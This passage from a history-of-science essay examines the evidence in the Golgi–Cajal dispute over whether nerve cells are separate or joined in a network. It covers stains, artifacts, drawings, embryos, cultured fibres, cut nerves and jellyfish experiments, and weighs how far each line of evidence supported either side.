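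In the monograph, Golgi criticises earlier anatomists for completing their observations with schemes "imagined to satisfy a theory". He promised that his own plates made no concession to art in the fineness and clarity of their details, and that he could demonstrate every line in them from his preparations. He had claimed less for his first published picture of tissue treated with the black reaction, which shows a piece of a dog's olfactory bulb. DeFelipe notes that it is labelled "semi-schematic".

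### What the surviving slides show

Most of Golgi's slides are lost, but Bentivoglio and colleagues examined 38 from his laboratory that remain in Pavia. Thirteen show the cerebellum, nine the cerebral cortex and nine the hippocampus. The rest show the spinal cord and spinal ganglia, except for one slide of isolated neurons. The sections are thick, so the researchers photographed them at depths 0.3 micrometres apart. They used one stack of 250 images, spanning about 75 micrometres, to build a three-dimensional model of two pyramidal cells in a rabbit's cortex.

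The slides support what Golgi wrote about dendrites. Bentivoglio and colleagues could follow the outer branches from one depth to the next by refocusing, and the model showed how fully the stain had filled them. They could trace axons only a short way from the cell body, though they saw some fork. In the white matter of the cerebellum, parallel bundles of blackened axons converge on a meshwork of fibres running in different directions. Bentivoglio and colleagues think Golgi probably lost track of individual fibres at such places. His sections were also about twice as thick as Cajal's, so more fibres overlapped.

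Golgi left dendritic spines out of his early drawings even though they were visible, probably because he feared they were artifacts. If so, he was careful about what he drew, which makes it odd that he was less suspicious of joins between axons.

The slides cannot settle the argument about the baskets. Most of the cerebellar ones hold tissue fragments full of stray precipitate, with an occasional recognisable Purkinje cell. It is also unclear how well the collection represents the material used for the famous plates. Golgi signed only six of the labels, and five of those are dated 1899, long after he published the monograph. By comparison, about 1,500 of Cajal's slides of the nervous system survive, and he prepared about 800 of them with the black reaction.

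### Seeing, drawing and inferring

Philosophers of science use the term theory-ladenness for the influence of observers' beliefs on what they notice, draw or report. The term goes back to Norwood Russell Hanson, an American philosopher, who argued in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958) that what people see depends partly on what they already know. In his opening example, two biologists look at the same stained slide. One sees a clot left by poor staining, and the other sees a "Golgi body", a structure inside the cell that Golgi had described in 1898. Cell biologists had disagreed in this way, and Mazzarello and colleagues recount that many took the structure for an artifact until electron microscopy confirmed in the 1950s that it was real.

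An anatomist's beliefs could affect his work at three stages. While looking, he might mistake crossing fibres for joined ones, or stop following a fibre once it reached the place he expected. While drawing, he chose which fibres to include and how to show the doubtful spots. In the text, he could state things about the tissue that were not in the image.

A camera lucida helps only with the drawing. Its mirror lays the microscope's image over a sheet of paper, so the observer sees the specimen and his own hand together. In 1893 the histologist Aleksander Dogiel used one to draw two nerve cells of the human retina joined by a thick, shared dendrite. DeFelipe presents the drawing as proof that the device did not prevent wrong observations. Dogiel's outlines may well be accurate, but a camera lucida copies shapes onto a flat page, and he still had to decide whether he was looking at one dendrite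 or two that overlapped. Golgi also used the device, and his laboratory had bought three by 1880. Dogiel did not find fusion everywhere. Cajal cites him as having confirmed, with a different stain, that the baskets only touch the Purkinje cells.

The evidence is strongest that Golgi inferred more than he could see. In 1885 he lost sight of the descending fibres and supposed that they joined others, and he did the same for a cortical axon in the legend to his plate of the cortex. The continuation of these fibres was a hypothesis, even though he joked that he suffered from "hypothesisphobia". Raviola and Mazzarello's comparison makes it likely that the theory later shaped his drawings too, although a change in the type of picture could explain some of the difference.

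There is much less evidence that belief altered what Golgi saw, because a thick, crowded section would look like a net even to someone with no theory. A passage in the monograph suggests he may even have seen the baskets. He describes a dense hedge of fibres at the border of the molecular and granular layers, many of which curve around the Purkinje cell bodies and branch as they go. He thought they were rising from the granular layer. If some were basket fibres coming down, he saw roughly what Cajal saw but mistook their direction. This is a guess, since other fibres do climb past the Purkinje cells at the same level.

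Cajal's drawings were not literal records either. He drew partly with the camera lucida and partly freehand. He based the semi-schematic figure in his Nobel lecture on reduced silver, a later method than the black reaction. It shows a basket cell, several baskets, the returning branches of Purkinje cell axons and a climbing fibre together, and a reader cannot tell whether all of these lay in one section or Cajal assembled them from several. In his 1889 figure of a cat's cerebellum, he drew "only some" of the axons and left an empty hollow where each Purkinje cell body would be. This makes the baskets easy to see but also removes many of the crossings where a sceptic might suspect a join. To his credit, he included a figure in the next plate meant to show how dense the twigs are when the stain is complete.

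Composite pictures were an accepted practice. In *Objectivity* (2007), a history of scientific images, Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison describe a long tradition in which the maker of an atlas drew the typical form, judged from many specimens. They contrast it with a nineteenth-century ideal that images should depend as little as possible on their maker's judgement. Golgi's promises about his plates come close to that later ideal, while Cajal's semi-schematic figures belong more to the older tradition. But a composite shows the anatomist's conclusion, so it cannot serve as independent evidence for that conclusion.

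It is hard to establish whether Cajal's beliefs affected what he saw. In his favour, he searched seven species and was willing to report doubtful endings. The axons of granule cells run along the fold as long, straight fibres, and in 1889 he could see them stop. He warned, however, that the stain might have failed to reveal the rest. He still argued that the fibres must be limited in length, because if they ran on until they reached the white matter, they should accumulate towards the ends of each fold. Instead they seemed to become fewer there, as the granular layer that supplies them thinned.

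Cajal was less careful about the baskets. In the body of the 1889 paper he admits that it is "impossible to say" whether the twigs in a basket fuse with one another. Since the twigs come from several cells, fusion would make the basket a small network of the kind Golgi believed in. Yet the paper's first conclusion is that the nerve fibres of the molecular layer are independent and do not anastomose. He had evidence that the branches stop at the Purkinje cells, but no evidence that they stay separate there.

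Other anatomists had described joins between axon endings and the cell bodies they touch. In a footnote to his 1906 Nobel lecture, Cajal dismissed these reports as hypotheses based on "accidental images". He may have been right about all of them, but his twenty-five years without a contrary observation are weaker evidence if he counted unwelcome images as accidents.

Golgi thought that supporters of the neuron doctrine were misrepresenting the evidence. FENS's *Lugaro Ernesto* (2020) recounts how in 1898 he accused the young psychiatrist Ernesto Lugaro of distorting and even suppressing facts about the cerebellum to defend the doctrine. The same account calls some of Lugaro's claims "half-baked", so the complaint had some basis.

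Cajal also went beyond his images when he explained what the baskets do. He suggested in 1889 that nervous action might pass by contact from the small cells to the Purkinje cell body and the first part of its axon. The tip of the basket forms a brush around that axon. Sotelo writes that electron microscopy in rats later showed no more than about two synapses in each brush, with supporting cells separating nearly all the rest of it from the axon. Basket cells turned out to inhibit Purkinje cells, partly, it seems, through an electric field around the axon. According to Sotelo, Cajal never considered that one nerve cell might inhibit another.

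## Rival stains and the structures they seemed to reveal

An anatomist who suspects that the black reaction has produced a false structure can look for the same structure with a different stain. Agreement between the two stains is stronger evidence that the structure is real if they are prone to different errors. If the second stain does not show the structure, that is evidence against it only if the stain would have revealed it had it been real. Microscopists relied on such comparisons in disputes over dendritic spines, threads inside nerve cells, nerve endings in the internal organs and the Golgi apparatus.

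### Dendritic spines

Dendritic spines are small protrusions on dendrites, where many synapses sit. Cajal described and named them in 1888, in the same paper on bird brains in which he reported free axon endings. The dendrites of Purkinje cells looked thorny, and at first he blamed a "tumultuous precipitation of the silver". He changed his mind because the thorns were always present and appeared even on slides where the deposit was otherwise delicate (quoted in DeFelipe, 2015, *The dendritic spine story*). By 1892 he had also found spines on the pyramidal cells of the cortex, and they had become one of his main examples of cells that communicate by contact. He argued that very thin axons lodge in the gaps between them.

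Golgi and Kölliker thought the spines were needle-shaped crystals of silver chromate on the surface of the cell. This was reasonable because silver chromate does form stray crystals, and at the time only the black reaction and its mercury version showed spines. Cajal took the agreement between the silver and mercury methods as clear evidence that spines were real. The two methods deposit different compounds, which are unlikely to form false spines of the same shape. But both methods fill cells with a growing metal salt that can spread where it should not.

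Cajal's better argument was based on where the spines appeared. They were on the same parts of the dendrites in every species, and never on the cell body, the base of the thick dendrites or the first stretch of the axon. If the spines were stray crystals, there was no obvious reason for them to be missing from the cell body. Still, something about the surface of thin dendrites might have attracted crystals, and only a stain without metal crystals could rule that out.

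Methylene blue was the natural stain to compare with the black reaction. The German physician Paul Ehrlich had found in 1886 that it colours nerve fibres when injected into the blood vessels of a living animal, and the results look very similar. In 1895 the anatomist Semi Meyer injected the dye under the skin and reported that he could not find any spines.

Cajal repeated Meyer's procedure and found that it left the dendrites too pale to show spines. He then modified it using two recent improvements. Albrecht Bethe, a German physiologist, had begun to fix the dye with ammonium molybdate so that it survived the later steps, and Dogiel had applied the dye directly to thin, freshly cut slices of brain. Cajal saw spines with the new procedure and published the result in 1896. DeFelipe lists other researchers who saw them with methylene blue over the next eight years.

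Meyer's failure to see spines proved little, because thin structures are the hardest to see with a pale dye. If a dendrite 2 micrometres thick absorbs 20 percent of the light passing through it, a spine neck 0.2 micrometres thick, dyed to the same strength, absorbs only about 2 percent, and blurring by the lens makes it fainter still. Silver chromate is so dark that a spine neck of the same thickness stands out.

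If a stain shows existing spines with probability *s* and never shows spines that do not exist, failing to see them multiplies the odds that they exist by 1 − *s*. Even odds fall to 1 to 20 in favour if *s* is 0.95, but only to 19 to 20 if *s* is 0.05. Meyer's pale dendrites suggest that *s* was close to zero for his stain.

Cajal's adjustments to the procedure could have created an artifact that matched what he expected to see, but he could judge the stain by how dark the dendrites were, and nobody doubted that dendrites existed. Methylene blue shares some possible errors with the metal methods. The tissue is dead or dying when it is examined, and the molybdate makes the dye insoluble, so grains of it could settle in the wrong place. However, needles of silver chromate cannot form in tissue that contains neither silver nor chromate, so Golgi and Kölliker's explanation was wrong.

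In 1901 Golgi drew spines in a picture of the dentate gyrus meant to illustrate his nerve network, although he did not mention them in the text. DeFelipe thinks the methylene blue results probably persuaded him that spines were real. In his Nobel lecture Golgi no longer treated them as artifacts, but he did not consider them very important, because similar structures occurred on axons and glia.

Even people who accepted that spines were real disagreed about what they were. Bethe drew them much as Cajal did but thought they were the starting points of a network that filled the grey matter between the cells. Hans Held, an anatomist in Leipzig, thought they were the ends of axons, incompletely stained and fused to the dendrite. Cajal answered Held in 1933 by pointing out that stains for neurofibrils, the fine threads inside nerve cells, show the thinnest axon endings but never the spines of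 pyramidal or Purkinje cells. He concluded that spines are not axon endings.

This inference from a negative result was much sounder than Meyer's, because the stain had been shown to work on other axon endings. The inference still depended on every axon ending containing neurofibrils, but Cajal had said in 1906 that these threads sometimes stop short of the tip. E. G. Gray's electron micrographs of synapses on spines, published in 1959, gave more direct evidence.

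### Neurofibrils

The stains that Cajal used against Held had earlier provided the most striking evidence for the reticular theory. In the 1890s the Hungarian zoologist István Apáthy, who worked mainly on worms and other invertebrates, reported that neurofibrils run from one nerve cell into the next. He and Bethe believed that only neurofibrils conduct impulses. If both claims were true, cell boundaries hardly mattered to how the nervous system works.

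Golgi told his Stockholm audience that Apáthy's results should imply "the destruction of the neuron theory", but he would not apply them to vertebrates, because nothing in the work on worms justified the step. In a passage that DeFelipe quotes, Sherrington also distinguished between invertebrates and vertebrates, accepting that many invertebrate nerve cells seemed to be continuous and arguing for separation only in vertebrates. He added that in several of the invertebrate cases nobody could show that impulses travelled in only one direction, as they do in spinal reflexes.

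In vertebrates, different stains showed different arrangements of the threads even within a single cell. Before staining, Bethe and the Italian psychiatrist Arturo Donaggio both treated tissue with a mordant, a substance that helps dye bind. Bethe saw separate threads that could pass from one dendrite to another without joining anything inside the cell, while Donaggio saw them enter the cell body and form a fine net around the nucleus.

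Golgi quoted a possible explanation from a researcher named Jäderholm, who thought the nets were artifacts of "agglutination", in which separate threads stick together. Jäderholm added that the cell's fluid could coagulate into a net and stain along with the threads. He thought this happened most often with Donaggio's method, much less with Cajal's, and very rarely with Bethe's or that of the Berlin neuropathologist Max Bielschowsky.

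Jäderholm's criticism applied to nets inside cells, so it did not directly answer the claim that threads cross between cells. It was also awkward for Cajal, who maintained, against Bethe, that the neurofibrils of each cell form a continuous network. Jäderholm ranked Bethe's method as less likely than Cajal's to produce a false network. Cajal could be wrong about the network and still be right that the neurofibrils stop at the edge of the cell.

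Cajal's own method, reduced silver, dates from 1903. He soaked tissue in silver nitrate and then treated it with a chemical like photographic developer, which turned the silver ions into dark metallic silver on the threads. The method worked on thick sections and on animals only a few days old, so he could often follow the threads along a whole branch. He saw them form small loops and rings in the fine end twigs of motor nerves, which meant that these threads turned back inside their own branch instead of continuing into the next cell.

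He also found that the threads change with the state of the animal. In a hibernating lizard, the threads in the large motor cells had gathered into thick cords. He compared these cells with the same kind in a lizard kept at 30°C for several hours. Fifteen-day-old rabbits showed similar changes after six hours at 10°C. The stain was the same throughout, so it could not explain the difference by itself, though temperature might have affected how readily the threads clumped during fixation. Cajal took the changes as evidence that neurofibrils are not a fixed system of wires.

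In his Nobel lecture, Ramón y Cajal said that he had looked for threads crossing between cells with the methods of Bethe, Simarro, Donaggio and Bielschowsky as well as his own, and had never found a join as clear and sharp as the free endings. Some of these methods deposit a dye and others metallic silver, so a fault in one recipe is less likely to have misled him. But the results are weaker evidence than five independent searches would be, because the methods share several limits. All of them colour threads and leave the cell's outer membrane invisible, all depend on the resolution of the light microscope, and a very thin thread that does cross may not stain at all.

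Held's work shows how little staining could do to settle the dispute. *Progress in Medicine*, a medical digest of the period, reported that he had found neurons to be entirely separate in embryos and early youth. Where an axon ended on another cell, he could see a line between them that bent light more strongly than its surroundings. In adults, however, he thought the endings fused with the cells they touched. Cajal preferred to study young animals, and evidence from them could not refute this claim about adults.

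Cajal replied with reduced silver stains of adult mammals, in which each ending contained its own small ring or net of neurofibrils. Held and others reported threads running from these rings into the cell beneath. Both sides were looking at the same endings and disputing a detail at most a few tenths of a micrometre across. Cajal demanded that a join be as clear as a free ending, which favoured his own view because a branch that stops in clear space is much easier to see than a thin bridge between two dark objects.

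Supporters of the reticular theory also disagreed with one another. Bethe linked nerve endings to a net on the surface of nerve cells, which he named after Golgi. Golgi replied that the structure was a sheath, only sometimes net-like, and unrelated to his diffuse nerve network. He also dismissed the "nervous grey" that Franz Nissl, a German psychiatrist, placed between the cells, because Nissl defined it only as whatever lay between the cells and the ends of the myelinated fibres. Cajal remarked that the reticular theory changed its form every five or six years.

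Neurofibrils are real structures made of bundled protein filaments, each about 10 nanometres thick, and they become visible in a light microscope when silver or dye collects on them. Guillery notes in *Early electron microscopic observations of synaptic structures in the cerebral cortex* that electron microscopy confirmed some of the observations the reticularists had relied on, but that most people ignored this because the neuron doctrine had already won. In vertebrates, the reticularists' main mistake was to infer that neurofibrils cross from cell to cell.

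### Nerve endings in the internal organs

Claims of continuity lasted longest for the autonomic nervous system, which controls the gut, the glands and the blood vessels. DeFelipe reproduces Dogiel's 1899 drawing of nerve cells from a dog's gall bladder as an example of images that supported the reticular theory. Between the two world wars, the Dutch anatomist Jan Boeke and the German anatomist Philipp Stöhr made much stronger claims. They used silver stains of Bielschowsky's type and reported that the finest autonomic fibres do not end but join in a closed net around the muscle and gland cells, and in places inside them. Stöhr called this net the terminal reticulum.

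Their critics replied that the silver had also stained connective tissue. The internal organs contain reticular fibres, very thin strands of collagen that branch and join around muscle and gland cells. These fibres take up silver so readily that pathologists stain them with methods closely related to Bielschowsky's. On a silver slide, a nerve fibre and a reticular fibre can both be black and about equally thin. An observer who follows a nerve to its last visible branches may therefore continue into a net of collagen without noticing.

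This kind of error is harder to detect than a stray crystal because the net really exists and appears in the same places in every good preparation. Cajal used the same kind of consistency to argue that dendritic spines were real, but here it would have supported the wrong conclusion. Comparing silver stains with each other does not help much either, since most of them darken both kinds of fibre.

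Methylene blue avoids this error because it leaves reticular fibres largely uncoloured, but it also colours structures other than nerves. The wall of the gut contains small branched cells, now called interstitial cells of Cajal, which Boeke took to be part of the nervous net. Cajal had found them with both methylene blue and the black reaction, but neither stain could show what kind of cell they were, and he thought they were simple neurons. Later work showed that they are not neurons, and that many of them set the rhythm of the gut's muscle.

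### The Golgi apparatus

The sceptics were wrong about the Golgi apparatus, the "Golgi body" of Hanson's example. In 1897 Golgi was studying the nerve cells of the spinal ganglia, whose T-shaped axons seemed to contradict dynamic polarization, when he noticed a small net inside the cell body. It was separate from the nucleus and the outer membrane, and unrelated to the diffuse nerve network. At first it stained only occasionally. Mazzarello and colleagues report that Golgi waited to publish until his pupil Emilio Veratti had found the net in other nerve cells and Golgi could stain it reliably in the Purkinje cells of a barn owl. He announced the "internal reticular apparatus" in April 1898.

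Cajal may have seen the structure first. He recalled treating a young rabbit's brain with potassium dichromate and gold chloride in 1891 or 1892 and obtaining a splendid picture of it. He did not publish the result because he could never repeat it.

Golgi's colleagues in Pavia soon found the apparatus in the adrenal gland, the pancreas and other organs. Many people elsewhere could not stain it and joked that the method needed the "water of Pavia". In 1902 Friedrich Kopsch confirmed the apparatus without silver, using osmium tetroxide, which turns black in tissue. By 1914 Cajal had concluded that it was a constant feature of living cells.

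Many cell biologists were still not convinced. Farquhar and Palade (1998), in *The Golgi apparatus*, explain that nobody could see the apparatus in living cells, and that the metal stains were unreliable and blackened many other structures. The silver and osmium methods were also too similar to provide a strong check on each other. Both required dead, fixed tissue, and in both a dark deposit might keep growing beyond the structure where it began.

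John Baker, a zoologist at Oxford, tested the osmium method in 1954. The usual view was that osmium blackened a fatty substance, so that the black net showed where this substance had been in the living cell. Baker, in *A Study of the Osmium Techniques for the 'Golgi Apparatus'*, compared osmium with Sudan black, a dye that colours fats, in cells from the lining of the mouse intestine. He used the same fixatives with both, so any difference had to arise after fixation. With one of these fixatives, Mann's fluid, he found the following:

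| Treatment after fixation | What appeared near the nucleus |
|---|---|
| Sudan black | Many separate spheres, mostly 0.4 to 1.4 micrometres across |
| Osmium tetroxide, about 8 days | Only the spheres were black |
| Osmium tetroxide, 11 to 14 days | Usually one irregular black mass, sometimes with clear spheres in it |

Baker concluded that most of the black material did not mark fat. He thought osmium might settle on the spheres first and then build up, like silver in a developing photograph, until it filled the spaces between them. He accepted that some other substance between the spheres might be blackening the osmium, but he knew of no clear evidence for one. He also admitted that the fixative might have created the spheres by separating fat from protein.

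In *An Investigation of the Golgi Apparatus*, Saul Wischnitzer of the University of Notre Dame tried to avoid stains by examining fresh mouse cells with a phase contrast microscope, which turns small differences in how material slows light into differences in brightness. He saw no net three to five minutes after isolating the cells. In liver cells left for two hours, a network of channels appeared near the nucleus, and he wrote that he would have taken it for the Golgi apparatus if he had not watched it form. He concluded that the stained nets were products of cell death.

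Earlier experiments also suggested that the Golgi net could be an artifact. Wischnitzer cited C. E. Walker and M. Allen, who in 1927 had produced Golgi nets artificially, and George Palade and Albert Claude, who in 1949 had obtained different Golgi figures just by changing the acidity. But Albert Dalton and Marie Felix, also using phase contrast, had reported a net in fresh, unstained cells of the epididymis, a duct of the testis. Wischnitzer suspected that their 4 percent salt solution had made the mitochondria clump together.

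At first the electron microscope seemed to support the sceptics. According to Mazzarello and colleagues, early studies interpreted the apparatus as "myelin figures", layered shapes that some fats form in water, and held that the preparation had created them in the cell. Then, in 1954, Dalton and Felix and, separately, Fritiof Sjöstrand and Viggo Hanzon described a stack of flattened membrane sacs surrounded by small vesicles, in the part of the cell where the metal stains had shown the net. Wischnitzer cited Sjöstrand and Hanzon's work in support of his own theory that the region held a fine dispersion of fat particles. Others found the same stacks in many kinds of cell, and in 1957 the London zoologist Dennis Lacy wrote that the apparatus was an established organelle, visible in living cells and in fixed cells without metal stain.

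With hindsight, Baker's observations were largely sound. A long osmium bath can blacken more than the structure, and the solid masses he saw were a poor guide to its shape. But his claim that there was no fat between the spheres relied too heavily on Sudan black. Membranes contain fat, but they are only about 7 nanometres thick. Light passing face-on through a stack of five sacs crosses ten membranes, or about 70 nanometres in total, compared with 400 to 1,400 nanometres in one of Baker's spheres. The dye may have been too faint to show the stack, just as Meyer's had been too faint to show spines.

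Electron microscopy was not a fully independent check either. *Golgi apparatus analyzed by cryo-electron microscopy* points out that the routine method also deposits heavy metals, including osmium, and removes the cell's water. It could therefore share some errors with the light microscopists' stains, although it showed membranes that no light microscope could resolve. Biochemists provided stronger evidence by breaking cells open and separating their parts. The fraction containing the stacks was rich in an enzyme that attaches sugar to proteins, which a deposit of osmium could not explain.

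Daniel Friend and Mary Murray connected the old images with the new ones by examining a single osmium preparation of mouse cells under both light and electron microscopes. According to the cell biologist Benjamin Glick, the light microscope showed a net above the nucleus, and the electron microscope showed that the net consisted of interconnected stacks of sacs. The osmium had blackened only the sacs on one side of each stack. Farquhar and Palade wrote in 1998 that the chemical reason for this was still unknown.

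## Embryos, cut fibres, cultured cells and electrical recording

Most of the stains in the dispute showed dead tissue, and in adult brains they were least clear at the last fine branches of the axon, which mattered most. From the late 1870s, some researchers looked for other evidence by examining nerve cells before the branches had grown, cutting fibres to see which cells were damaged, and studying animals with simpler nervous systems. Later, researchers timed impulses and recorded from inside single cells. Much of this work still relied on a light microscope, but little of it depended on tracing a stained fibre to its tip in an adult brain.

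### Nerve cells in the embryo

Wilhelm His published his results on human embryos in October 1886. He stained the tissue with haematoxylin, a dye that colours cell nuclei strongly, and found that the early nervous system is a mass of independent cells. He called them neuroblasts and thought each one later sends out a nerve fibre as an extension of its own body. He suggested, in words quoted by Bock, that the nervous system becomes easier to understand if one "abandons the idea" that a fibre must be continuous with the part it affects.

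A fibre that grows out of one cell has a free end at least while it is growing, so a continuous network could form only if the fibre later fused with something. Other theories of development did not require this fusion. Victor Hensen, a physiologist in Kiel, had proposed that dividing cells never separate completely and that the thin bridges left between them become nerve fibres. The nervous system would then be continuous from the start. Several embryologists, including Francis Balfour and Anton Dohrn, thought instead that a long fibre forms from a chain of cells, and Bethe took a similar view. In that case a neuron would not be a single cell, whether or not its ends fused with other cells.

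Observations of the human embryos could not exclude either theory. Haematoxylin colours the thin extensions of a cell only weakly, so a fine bridge could escape notice, and each embryo shows a single moment of development. Golgi criticised the stain in 1906. He said the black reaction made it possible to follow a nerve process from its cell body to the first muscle segment in a chick embryo after four days of incubation. Ordinary stains had missed such detail, so he saw little reason to trust them when they showed no connections.

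Golgi's criticism was fair, because a light microscopist can miss a connection, but his supporting example was wrong. He said that anatomists had until recently thought the cells of the Malpighian layer, the living part of the skin's surface, were independent, and that anyone could now show bundles of fibrils passing from one cell to the next. Electron microscopists later found that the fibrils stop at the membrane on each side, where a junction called a desmosome holds the two cells together.

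No study of young embryos could answer his other objection, that cells which start out separate might fuse later.

### Harrison's living cultures

In *Further experiments on the development of peripheral nerves* (1906), the American zoologist Ross Harrison argued that comparing normal embryos of successive ages would never satisfy everyone, and that only experiment might settle the matter. The next year, at Johns Hopkins University, he found a way to watch a nerve fibre grow.

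In *Observations on the living developing nerve fiber*, Harrison (1907) took frog embryos about 3 millimetres long, before he could recognise any nerve cells in them. He cut out pieces of the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord and put each one on a glass coverslip, in a drop of lymph from an adult frog. The lymph clotted and held the tissue still. He turned the coverslip upside down over a hollowed slide, sealed the rim with paraffin and examined the tissue under high magnification from day to day. The pieces lived for a week, and a few for nearly four weeks.

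Fibres grew out of the tissue into the clot. They were about 1.5 to 3 micrometres thick, and each ended in a swelling with fine filaments that changed shape so fast that Harrison had trouble drawing them. One fibre grew almost 20 micrometres in 25 minutes (roughly 0.8 micrometres a minute), and another grew just over 25 micrometres in 50 minutes (roughly 0.5 micrometres a minute). At those speeds, the longest fibre he saw, which measured 0.2 millimetres, would have taken between four and seven hours to grow.

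Clotting lymph also forms threads, so Harrison had to check that the fibres came from nerve tissue. He kept pieces of future muscle, yolk, notochord (the embryo's supporting rod) and belly skin in the same way, and none produced such fibres. In another experiment he removed four or five segments of an embryo's spinal cord, put a cylinder of clotted blood or lymph in the gap, and let the wound heal. Within two to four days, bare fibres from the brain and the front part of the cord had grown a considerable distance into the clot, with no sheath cells beside them. These fibres could not have formed from a chain of cells or from bridges left by cell division, because the clot contained neither.

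Harrison concluded that a nerve fibre is an outflow of living matter from a central cell, and that no other cells take part. He published a fuller account in 1910. The evidence that no other cells take part is very good, but the evidence that each fibre belongs to just one cell is weaker. In several cultures of tissue from the gill region he saw fibres arise from individual cells, but many others began inside a mass of tissue where he could not follow them. When he tried to preserve his cultures and cut them into sections, the fibres tore off short.

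*Development of Nerve Fibers Is Observed* (Adler, 2023) dates Harrison's work to the spring of 1907. A few months earlier, Golgi had told his audience in Stockholm that nobody had been able to rule out connections between nerve elements from the very beginning of development. Harrison ruled them out between the spinal cord and distant tissues, but not between neighbouring cells inside the cord. He also could not show what a growing tip does when it reaches another nerve cell, because his fibres grew into a clot that contained nothing for them to fuse with.

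### Cutting nerve fibres

In 1850 the English physiologist Augustus Waller showed that a nerve fibre dies if a cut separates it from its cell body. August Forel used a related method, which he had learned in Munich from Bernhard von Gudden. He cut bundles of fibres in the brain and later looked for the parts that had wasted away. In January 1887 he reported that the damage did not spread beyond the cells whose fibres he had cut. He inferred that nerve cells touch one another without joining into a continuous network.

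The inference assumes that damage would spread through a continuous network. In 1906 Golgi called the proof drawn from Waller's law "completely worthless" and asked why anyone should apply the law to single cells. He maintained that a cut has a general effect on wide areas of the nervous system, and he saw no conflict between Waller's law and close connections through the diffuse nerve network.

Golgi could have made a stronger case. In a continuous network, a branch cut off from one cell body might survive on supplies from another, and the damage would then stop partway along even without a membrane there. Skeletal muscle shows that something similar is possible. A muscle fibre is a long syncytium, and after a local injury one stretch can die while the rest survives behind a newly formed membrane. A sharp limit to the damage therefore does not prove that a boundary existed before the injury.

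Damage can spread even between neurons that are not fused. If an animal loses an eye, cells in the part of the brain that receives the optic nerve shrink because they have lost their input, although their own fibres are uncut and a synaptic cleft separates them from the dying optic nerve fibres. Golgi was right that a cut can affect more than the injured cells, but this is not evidence for his network.

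Forel's result moderately favours separate cells, so calling it "completely worthless" is still too strong. He reported that the damage from cutting fibres always stopped at the edge of a cell, as it should if the cells were separate. If fused branches kept each other alive, the limit of the damage should instead depend on how many neighbours a branch had and how many fibres the experimenter cut. The support is only moderate because wasted cell bodies are much easier to see than dying end branches. An axon that had died right up to its tips beside a healthy neighbour would have been decisive, but anatomists could not reliably stain dying axon endings until the middle of the twentieth century.

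Cut nerves outside the brain and spinal cord can grow back, and anatomists disagreed about where the new fibres came from. Bethe believed that cells in the isolated outer part could rebuild the fibres without help from the centre, which fitted the idea that fibres form from chains of cells. Aldo Perroncito, working in Golgi's own laboratory, found that new fibres always came from existing fibres still connected to their cells of origin, and never from chains of cells in the outer part.

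Golgi reported this in his Nobel lecture, although it went against other opponents of the neuron doctrine. He also refused to rely on claims that a nerve cell forms from several cells, because he found the data "hardly conclusive". But he would not count Perroncito's result in favour of the doctrine. He said it proved that nerve fibres have a central origin, but that this was "a long way from meaning" that each fibre comes from one corresponding cell, since collaterals connect the fibres in complicated ways inside the brain and spinal cord. His reasoning is sound, because regrowth in a leg nerve does not show how collaterals end in the spinal cord.

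Cajal drew a firmer conclusion from his own work on the same problem. In his Nobel lecture, quoted by Thomson (2021) in *Circuits and Synapses*, he said he had disproved the chain theory "in the most incontrovertible fashion", and he blamed the theory partly on impatient people who avoided difficult methods such as Golgi's. He also regretted that His, who had died in 1904, had lived to see younger experimenters treat his discoveries as errors. Cajal and Golgi's laboratory did at least agree about the facts of regrowth.

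### Jellyfish, lobsters and hagfish

The earliest evidence for separate nerve fibres came from jellyfish, although they behaved as if their fibres were joined. French (1970), in *Some Concepts of Nerve Structure and Function in Britain, 1875-1885*, describes how the physiologist George Romanes began to experiment on jellyfish at his summer home in Scotland in 1873. When he cut away the rim of the swimming bell, the bell stopped beating but still contracted if he pinched it or gave it an electric shock. He then made long interlocking cuts in the bell, and waves of contraction still passed through the remaining tissue. When he gradually narrowed a strip of tissue, the wave eventually stopped completely at a single point. Romanes inferred that excitation ran along fine lines of nerve tissue in a mesh so dense that some path nearly always survived the cuts. Like almost everyone at the time, he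 supposed that the lines joined.

In late summer 1877 Romanes invited his friend Edward Schäfer to look for these lines under the microscope. Schäfer stained the common jellyfish *Aurelia* with gold chloride and found a dense web of nerve fibres beneath the muscle. But each fibre was "nowhere structurally continuous with" any other. The fibres were a few millimetres long, often ran close beside one another, and ended freely. Schäfer wrote that this separation had at first seemed almost incredible, given what Romanes had found. He suggested that one fibre might excite the next by some kind of induction, electrical or otherwise.

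The Royal Society sent Schäfer's paper to two referees. The zoologist E. Ray Lankester thought the fibres were probably connective tissue, partly because they ended without connecting to anything, which in his view no known nerve did. He was using the belief that nerve fibres join to reject an observation that they do not. The other referee, Allen Thomson, supported publication, but after looking at some of the specimens he was less sure than Schäfer about the endings. He reported that some fibres did stop suddenly, while others grew finer until he lost them in the surrounding tissue. His doubt was reasonable, and it applied equally to fibres stained with the black reaction.

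The Society's committee asked Schäfer to withdraw the paper until he had more evidence. It changed its mind after the brothers Oskar and Richard Hertwig published a study of jellyfish nerves, although the study did not describe separate fibres. French thinks their work convinced the committee that Schäfer had in fact seen nerve tissue.

Romanes also took time to accept the result. In September 1877 he wrote to Schäfer that it would need "a great deal of demonstration" to convince him. By 1885 he believed it and suggested that fibres in the spinal cord might influence each other in the same way, without anatomical continuity. Together, his cuts and Schäfer's stains show that a sheet of separate fibres can pass excitation around almost any obstacle. The free spread of impulses was therefore poor evidence for a continuous network, though it had seemed to require one. Few anatomists noticed this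 work. French found it very hard to trace any effect of it on His or Forel, and Cajal seems never to have heard of it.

Fridtjof Nansen's monograph of 1887 is better known. FENS's *On Fridtjof Nansen's contribution to neuroscience* (2021) calls him "father of the Neuron Doctrine". He was then curator of a museum in Bergen, and had gone to Pavia in April 1886 to learn more about the black reaction. He used it, along with ordinary dyes, on lobsters, worms, molluscs and sea squirts, and more briefly on the hagfish, a primitive vertebrate.

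In *The Structure and Combination of the Histological Elements of the Central Nervous System* (1887), Nansen argued that slicing produced the fine mesh seen in thin sections of the "dotted substance", the dense tissue between the nerve cell bodies of invertebrates. Several earlier writers had described a real network there. The tissue consists largely of thin tubes, and a tube cut across appears as a small ring, so many tubes cut side by side look like a net.

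He supported this with two observations on sea squirts. Near the ends of the brain, where the tubes run parallel, lengthwise sections showed long lines instead of a mesh, spaced about as far apart as the meshes were wide. A true net would look like a net from both directions. He also soaked the tissue until its elements came loose, and the tubes separated easily, with no sign of a join. This is one of the better arguments about an artifact in the dispute, because it explains how the false structure arises and predicts where it should disappear.

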